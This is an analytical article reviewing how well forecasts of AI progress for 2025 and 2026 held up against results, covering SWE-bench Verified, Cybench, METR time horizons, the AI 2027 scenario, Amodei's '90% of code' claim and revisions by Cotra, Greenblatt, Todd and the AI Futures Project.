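Respondents to an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, also predicted the year-end scores that Pimpale and colleagues forecast. So did users of the forecasting website Metaculus, whose pooled predictions appear in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. For SWE-bench Verified, the AI Digest median was 88% and the Metaculus figure 89.3%, both slightly further from the result of 80.9% than the two-step method's 87%. For Cybench, they were 62% and 70.3%, against a result of 82%. Both groups and the two-step method were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. The Metaculus figures came from only 8 to 12 people per question,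 yet on Cybench they were closer than the median of the much larger AI Digest survey.

The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, almost exactly right. Its participants were forecasting the best score anyone would achieve, while the low-elicitation forecast of 0.73 was not an estimate of that score. People are quite good at adjusting for this difference informally, even when they have too little data to model it with an equation.

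A prediction market combines traders' judgements into the price of a bet. If a contract that pays $1 when a model passes a certain score costs 30 cents, the implied probability is about 30%. Traders who disagree can profit by buying or selling, which moves the price, so it tends to reflect new information quickly. The price is only useful as a forecast if enough people trade on the exact question.

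### Asking AI systems to forecast

AI forecasters have recently become about as accurate as very good human ones on short-term questions. Metaculus compares them in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered 99 of the same questions, on subjects from elections to car deliveries. Metaculus pooled each team's forecasts and compared them with a logarithmic score. When an event happens, the bots' score is:

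100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots had given 72% to an event that happened and the professionals had given it 80%, the bots would score −10.5. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about a fifth less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 their average was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer round, a difference not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.935).

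The top four individuals in the summer were still human professionals. Adding more bots to a team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because the many weak forecasts outweighed the good ones. People and bots could both enter the Metaculus Cup, another Metaculus contest that summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows bots in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August, and AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September.

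The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on the institute's own test. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

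Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than that price by 11 August. After allowing for the number of comparisons, it found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market. An AI system could therefore score well largely by copying the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that a system tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection matters for coding benchmarks, where there may be no market to copy.

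There is much less evidence about how well AI systems forecast AI progress. *FutureEval Spring Results* includes the prompt for Metaculus's own bots, which instructs them to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice suits most news questions, but it would mislead a bot forecasting a benchmark whose best score has doubled in a year, unless the bot treats the trend as the status quo. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports several models' predictions of benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. The models all expected improvement but disagreed widely about how much, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when tool use was allowed. At most one of several widely different forecasts can be close to right, so a forecaster who asks only one model may get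 a forecast that is far off.

### Choosing a method for each target

The exponential formula is the natural choice for forecasting METR's next published time horizon. Over six months, the choice between a plausible exponential and a slowly bending S-curve usually affects the forecast less than the choice of doubling time.

For an established benchmark with scores in the middle of its range, the forecaster can use the two-step method, or fit a straight line in log-odds if ratings are missing. The forecaster should set the ceiling below 100% when some problems are faulty, and should use past scores obtained with the same level of elicitation as the score that will settle the question. A new benchmark such as FrontierCode 2.0 has too few results to fit its own trend. Ho and colleagues suggest using the general capability scale to forecast scores on benchmarks that few models have been tested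 on, after checking that the benchmark doesn't favour one company's models. This check is essential when the benchmark tests coding.

For uplift, the formula mainly shows what follows from a given baseline and doubling time. A firm forecasting its own developers' speedup next year should measure their current speedup and use that as the baseline, because Anthropic's staff and METR's volunteers may be poor stand-ins. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same difficulty for trend extrapolation in general, since it is unclear how measurable scores relate to the ability people want to predict.

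Whether a company will release a model by March or publish its score on a certain test depends on decisions that are hard to predict from past scores. For single events like these, pooled judgement is a better starting point than extrapolating a trend, and a good AI forecaster is inexpensive to add to the pool. Pooled judgement can also be used to adjust a numerical forecast, preferably after the forecaster has written down what the trend alone predicts, so that they can check later whether the adjustment helped.

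## How accurate were the forecasts for 2025?

Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate on average, but forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest tasks. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted that events would move faster than they did, though the size of that error depends heavily on what one counts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, but his wording was so loose that people were still arguing a year later about whether he had been right.

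### What 421 people expected

The largest set of forecasts comes from the AI Digest survey. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Respondents could skip questions, and each benchmark question received between 345 and 380 answers.

Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were therefore more inclined than most people to expect rapid progress.

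Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark by 31 December 2025. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, RE-Bench, OSWorld (simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). The other questions were about OpenAI's risk ratings, public concern about AI, and revenue. The median revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Each forecast in the table is the median of the respondents' median estimates.

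| Benchmark | Score at the time | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | No result | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | No result | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because the errors of two groups of forecasters offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 percentage points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. Epoch AI thinks the second group gave too much weight to one release.

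The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because the test's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live web pages, so an agent's score can change when the pages do.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each score, and those intervals were about the right width. On average across the five benchmarks, they contained the result 81% of the time: 87% for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. But five outcomes is a small sample, and one more strong release in December could have pushed results outside many people's intervals at once. Only about two in five respondents gave a usable interval, and they may have been the more careful ones.

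### Too high on SWE-bench Verified

A forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9% sounds like a small error. Log-odds make it look larger:

- Score after o3, 71.7%: 0.93
- Median forecast, 88%: 1.99
- Result, 80.9%: 1.44

Forecasters expected a gain of 1.06 and got 0.51, so a seven-point miss in the score was a twofold miss in progress.

That calculation depends on the baseline, which is disputed. In its mid-2025 review, AI Digest declined to count o3's 71.7% because, by its account, OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem. A developer fixing a real bug doesn't have the hidden tests needed to pick the best of five patches that way. The best score AI Digest did count in December 2024 was 62%. From that baseline, the score rose 19 points during 2025 instead of 9, and the gain in log-odds was 0.95, nearly two-thirds of the 1.50 that the forecast implied. Some respondents started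 from 55%, because the organisers updated the figures in the survey several weeks after it opened. Progress fell short of the forecast from all three baselines, but forecasters who want to learn from the miss need to know which one they used.

A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning. Some thought the new reasoning models were especially suited to coding problems. Others pointed out that AI companies work hard to raise this particular score, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model. Still others argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and forecast a score near 90%, where they expected it to level off.

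Epoch AI considers all of these arguments broadly right and found it slightly puzzling that the score didn't get closer to 90%. It suggests that the gap may be due to chance and that forecasters shouldn't change their methods much because of it. A better explanation comes from OpenAI's later audit, which found enough unfair problems to limit a model that hasn't memorised the answers to about 84%, below the median forecast. The forecasters chose a reasonable curve but set its ceiling too high.

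Some of the survey's best forecasters made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high overall, with FrontierMath the main exception. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who came tenth, did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

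### Too low on Cybench

On Cybench, respondents expected a gain of 1.11 in log-odds, but the actual gain was 2.14. Their forecast was 20 points too low, and an outdated baseline may explain almost half of that error. The survey gave the best score as 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI Digest didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the expected gain to 45% gives a forecast of 71%, which is 11 points too low.

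The respondents' explanations account for some of the rest. Several said the tasks were hard but did not extend any trend, and it is unclear how they arrived at a number. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, since evidence that a model is good at hacking could bring unwelcome scrutiny. But Anthropic published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had rebuilt from the original 40.

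Forecasters considered both what models could do and what companies wanted when predicting scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They correctly expected companies to push for high scores on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't improve their forecast because the problems in the benchmark limited the score. Their theory about Cybench was plausible but wrong.

The two misses don't point to a general bias towards optimism or pessimism. Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

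### Ten forecasters who were too sure

A much smaller group was further off. Ten people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?* (2025) between 9 and 17 February 2025. Their combined forecast had a median of 94.2%, with the middle half between 90.5% and 96.9%. Measured in log-odds from a baseline of 71.7%, the median implied more than three times the progress that happened.

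A result should fall outside the middle half of a forecast half the time, so the miss alone is weak evidence of a poor forecast, and its size matters more. A bell curve in log-odds, fitted to the group's median and lower quartile, gives about a 5% chance of a score at or below the actual 80.9%. The curve seems a fair approximation, because it also comes close to the 0.4% chance that the group gave to scores below 64.6%.

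The forecast should have been less confident, even given what people knew in February 2025. Its median was 94.2%, a score that requires a model to solve almost every problem, including any with faulty tests. Errors in such problem sets are common, so a careful forecaster would have assigned much more probability to scores below 90%. The group also had only ten people, so it was unlikely to include someone with a very different view who would widen the range.

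Other Metaculus users made a milder version of the same error. On Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), 15 people's pooled estimate was at one point 7 January 2026. Users answering the site's copy of the AI Digest question started at 89.3%, but their latest estimate on Metaculus is 81.8%, very close to the result. They evidently updated as new scores came out, so the latest estimate is weak evidence of how well they can forecast most of a year ahead.

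### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027* describes a future scenario month by month and includes numerical forecasts. One of its clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where it forecast a score of 85% and the actual score was 74.5%. Measured in log-odds, the score rose by about a sixth of the predicted gain.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the whole scenario by calculating a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1x means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5x means it moved half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI was worth that much in October. Growth predicted to take about two months took about six, so the pace was roughly a third.

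The group then sorted its 15 predictions into categories, averaged each category, and averaged the results. The overall pace was between 58% and 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians, and the group summarised this as roughly 65%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected those figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what the models can do.

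The choice of average shifts the projected date for full automation of coding by about 11 months. The scenario has AI take over coding completely in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 84% of the scenario's pace, that would happen around May 2027, and at 58%, around April 2028. The stated reason for preferring the lower figures is sensible, but a reader who cares about computing power could just as reasonably choose the higher ones.

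The accuracy of the time horizon forecast also depends on which version is scored. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, and its curve rose faster than the authors' model implied. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66x the pace of that curve, but at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario. The 0.66x figure is the right one for scoring the authors' public record, since readers saw that curve, but the 1.04x figure is better evidence about whether their method works.

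The multiplier also fails to distinguish slow growth from a wrong starting point. Uplift scored poorly mainly because the scenario's baseline for it, set before METR published its first trial, was too high. The AI Futures Project told a reader that uplift had clearly grown during 2025 and that marking the scenario down for it was "arguably" too harsh.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and had begun to grade uplift inside the companies separately from uplift with public models. Progress may have sped up between the two gradings, but the higher grade is poor evidence of it because the method changed. By November, they calculated that one quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research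 at Anthropic, was five months ahead of the scenario. That calculation rests on METR's estimate of progress at the company, which was very uncertain.

Progress slower than the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was too optimistic. As Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast. It has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, while their rough median in April 2025 was 2028. If their views were well calibrated, reality was more likely than not to fall behind the scenario. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

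Most of the scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numerical forecasts. As predicted, coding agents began to make substantial changes on their own but remained unreliable. But few people instructed them through office chat programs such as Slack, and the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, not the predicted three to nine. Descriptions like these are easier to get right because the people who wrote them also judge whether events came close enough.

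### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made his prediction on 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs. According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, how its parts fit together and whether the design was secure.

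The six-month deadline was 10 September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, which code counted or how to measure it.

Most people took him to mean all code everywhere. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported the claim as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from his twelve-month forecast. On this reading he was wrong. In September, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but doubling either estimate would still leave it below 90%.

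A more generous reading limits the claim to merged code at Anthropic, meaning code that staff have accepted into the company's shared codebase. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) put the AI-written share at about 50% in October 2025, partly on the basis of private conversations with employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at more than 80% in May 2026, after the deadline had passed, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The 80% may be an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people.

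The prediction may have come true at Anthropic if the count includes single-use scripts. Redwood Research guessed that, with those scripts included, the share was closer to 90% than to 50%, though it is hard to measure. Anthropic says its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code.

The prediction was true of some teams. In the autumn of 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that 90% was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Many news reports carried only the first answer. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months. Cherny's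 experience shows what was possible at a company with a strong incentive to use its own product, but it came after the deadline and is weak evidence about an average team.

Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as a measure. Taylor also found that most predictions about 2025 in a yearly collection were too optimistic, but noted that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be optimists.

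In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that AI had come to write 90% of lines of code "at least at some places", but he called this "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had misheard his forecast as a prediction that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described several much harder milestones between the two, such as AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.

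The first reading is the plainest, because "the code" in an answer about programmers' jobs seems to mean the code that programmers in general would otherwise write. By that standard, the prediction failed. If it referred only to code merged at Anthropic, it was probably right about the direction but wrong about the date. Todd suggests correcting for such delays, since what company leaders said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% after 14 months roughly fits that pattern.

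The dispute lasted because each side could cite a true number. It also mattered that Amodei, who made the prediction, ran the company with the best data. For more than a year, Anthropic published no estimate, with a stated method, of the share of code written by AI. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should publish such figures in formal documents, where it has more reason to be exact than Amodei does in an interview.

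Redwood Research had to make up its own rules for grading the claim. It counted code that Anthropic staff merge for work a human employee might have done, and left out one-off scripts and material that models generate for training other models. It also had to guess how confident Amodei was, and took "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance that the claim would come true within six months. Amodei could have settled how to grade it by adding one sentence in March 2025, for example that Claude would write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase during September, by a count that the company would publish in October.

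## How accurate have the forecasts for 2026 been?

Most forecasts for 2026 that can already be checked were too low, including some that looked bold in January. The errors are less independent than they seem, because many of the forecasters relied on METR's data and discussed it with one another. The year also has a few weeks left, and a forecast of the best result by 31 December can be shown to be too low before then, but not too high until the year ends.

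### Twenty-four hours by December

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. One was for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

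Cotra later explained that the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to slightly under 20 hours. She went higher because recent models might have been improving faster, though the evidence was ambiguous. The calculation starts from 5 hours and covers the thirteen months from Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025 to the end of 2026:

- Doubling every 7 months: 5 × 2^(13/7) = 18 hours
- Doubling every 4.3 months: 5 × 2^(13/4.3) = 41 hours

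The second rate is the 131-day doubling time that METR calculated for models since 2023 and published about two weeks after Cotra's forecast. Her 80th percentile therefore roughly matched a continuation of the recent trend, and she gave anything faster only a 20% chance. The table shows the doubling time each figure implies.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time from 5 hours | Where it comes from |
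|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 8.2 months | Cotra's 20th percentile |
| 18 hours | 7 months | Long-run trend |
| 24 hours | 5.7 months | Cotra's median |
| 40 hours | 4.3 months | Cotra's 80th percentile |
| 61 hours | 3.6 months | METR's rate of November 2026 |
| 100 hours | 3.0 months | Cotra's guess in March |

Uncertainty about the baseline alone could have made Cotra's interval as wide as it was. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, from METR's data file, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Even if Cotra had known the growth rate exactly, that uncertainty would have given a 24-hour forecast a range of about 13 to 51 hours.

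### A hundred hours, seven weeks later

On 5 March Cotra, who had since joined METR, called her forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's new estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but its interval was so wide that she didn't take it literally and looked at the results on long tasks. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set with estimated lengths of more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of it.

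Cotra also argued that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. Several people can divide a month-long project into parts, which they can't usefully do when debugging one failing test. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and hand out pieces of a project of any size. She expected this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it worked well, the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching jump in the models' ability.

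Either number is hard to check because the tasks METR was using at the time can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best available check is Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November update, which used METR's new, longer tasks. According to press reports on the new figures, models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a working week.

If a working week means 40 hours, the outcome is at Cotra's 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high about one time in five, so the January forecast was a modest miss. At METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon that was 40 hours in November would have passed 24 hours around the end of August.

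The March guess looks worse than the January median. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five more months, while the January median of 24 hours was only 0.7 doublings too low. On a logarithmic scale, any result below 49 hours is closer to 24 than to 100. The comparison is rough because "about a working week" is imprecise and both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November. Still, Cotra may have overcorrected. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 in November implies a doubling time of more than five months, whereas going from 5 hours to 40 over the whole year implies four. Either METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high or the new tasks give lower horizons, and in both cases 12 hours was a poor baseline for the forecast.

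The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 in January, and Cotra expected it to reach 169 by the end of the year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so with seven weeks left in the year, the best score had risen 20 points instead of the 15 she forecast.

### Ten milestones

In August, Cotra scored another part of her January list. In each of five areas, she had named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she put at about 20%. The table shows her verdicts as of 13 August.

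| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Met: finish a Pokémon game | Not met: match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 |
| Logistics | Unclear: organise a child's birthday party | Not met: organise a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Close: a coherent four-minute film | Not met: a ten-minute film of festival standard |
| Game design | Probably met: a simple visual novel | Not met: an excellent ten-hour text adventure |
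| Mathematics | Met: the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Disputed: a paper fit for a top journal |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still turn out about right. They implied that AI would manage four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had managed two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones.

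The list provides little evidence about coding tools. Designing a game involves writing software, but none of the ten tasks is ordinary work on an existing codebase. Cotra also pointed out that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. A verdict can also depend heavily on a task's wording, as with the mathematics paper. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked, but several people replied to Cotra that the agents still couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper.

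### Dates that kept moving earlier

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. Those forecasts can't be scored yet, but the changes to them show how often events in 2026 surprised the forecasters.

In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. It did so partly because METR's new task set gave a faster trend, which Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had continued. Part of the shift therefore came from the change of tasks rather than from new models. Lifland cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, while Kokotajlo cut his to 4 and also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated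 Coder would need. The group also gave some weight to the rapid spread of coding agents, and a little to repeated claims by researchers at AI companies that automated research was close.

The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project felt somewhat more confident, partly because its three methods of dating the milestone agreed. Two of the three forecasters still set their own dates later than the model's. Brendan Halstead thought a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland chose a later date to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, as he had in 2025, when his median was 2030 and the model's was December 2028. He now thought his 2030 median had been the better forecast.

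On 10 November the group made a much larger change in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, so it would normally come after an Automated Coder. In August Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and he gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

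The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which fits 2^0.8 = 1.74. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive the model had produced, gave a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance.

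If an event with a probability under 4% happened, that would suggest a serious failure of the model, but nobody observed the 1.7 directly. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI's share would be only about 1.2 times. The forecast was also about the pace of research, so it could be wrong even if the group had correctly predicted the ability of coding agents.

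Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the new milestone using several methods, which gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic has published about its own staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The group said it had hurried the work and might have made modelling errors.

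Every update in 2026 moved the dates earlier, but in 2025 they had moved later. The authors' rough median when they published *AI 2027* was 2028, for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder, and by December 2025 both medians were later than 2028. If every revision had gone the same way, it would suggest that the group changes its mind too slowly, because a well-calibrated forecaster can't know in advance which way the next revision will go.

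### Greenblatt's round trip

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought there was about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% after GPT-5 came out that August, as he explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

Greenblatt had thought that larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour time horizons by then. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He noticed that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, but suspected that this reflected a single jump with the release of o3, followed by a return to something closer to the old rate. He expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years.

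That forecast was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, fifteen months of growth at his rate gives about 15 hours by November 2026, well short of a working week. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes using its new tasks, which accounts for nearly half of the shortfall, measured in doublings. Starting from 214 minutes, his rate gives 23 hours, and the 135-day doubling time he had seen in the data gives 37.

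He changed his mind again in February and March 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2's coding version had both exceeded his expectations, which could have been chance, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded them too. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026.

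Greenblatt also changed his view because of his own experiments. He built a scaffold that directed many agents and gave it two very large software projects whose results were easy to check. With an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was poor. The agents could write their own tests and use them to keep improving the software, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. On an AI research task that needed good ideas, they made between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress.

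He had expected agents' horizons on large, easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought the true factor was around 20, and possibly well over 100. He predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time at such tasks, even ones that would take a person years or decades. No benchmark yet covers tasks of that length well enough to test this prediction. He also saw evidence for slower progress, since agents' judgement was poor in many areas and seemed to be improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

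After two revisions, Greenblatt's estimate was slightly under 30%, close to his original 25%. In hindsight, he gave too much weight to one disappointing summer. He said his numbers were unstable and he had changed them noticeably within a week.

### Todd's scorecard

In October, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

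Much of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table shows three of the questions he reviewed, all about the end of 2026.

| Question | Most forecasters | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming problems) | Below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
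| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

Only the first two forecasts concern coding. LiveCodeBench Pro tests self-contained puzzles, not work on a large codebase, and the best score was more than double Todd's forecast within months of his joining the panel. The time horizon is closer to what a coding agent does, and the forecasts for it were much more accurate. Since 80% horizons tend to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, was close.

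Todd looked back at an article he had written in March 2025 and at panel questions he had answered himself, then added some striking predictions about mathematics, so his set of questions isn't representative. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The survey's date was far too late, but that is little evidence about the accuracy of software forecasts. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

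Scoring the year-end forecasts in October may have made underestimates look too common. A forecast counted as an underestimate if the benchmark had already passed it, but benchmarks that were still behind had two more months to catch up. Todd's clearest candidate for an overestimate, a revenue forecast, was therefore still undecided.

His verdict that company leaders were "slightly too optimistic" also depends on which of their predictions he counted. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in January 2026, listed three that failed in 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei made his prediction about 90% of code. Altman's prediction still looked premature in November, when Hong found that no model met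 Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The verdict fits Amodei's forecast but understates how wrong Musk's and Altman's were.

### One surprise, counted many times

Cotra, Greenblatt, Todd and the AI Futures Project all underestimated something in 2026, but their forecasts are not four independent tests. All of them used METR's time horizons, and Cotra works at METR. Kokotajlo based his August estimate of uplift partly on a private estimate by Greenblatt, and he partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on the doubling time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Her article came out four days before the AI Futures Project's November update, and both relied on METR's report about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*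 that the report moved many people towards earlier dates.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how forecasters across the field moved their expected dates for AGI sharply earlier after the first reasoning models appeared. In the second half of 2025, they moved them back to even later than before those models. Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% was part of this second shift. Forecasters who started 2026 with those later dates were likely to all be surprised if progress stayed fast.

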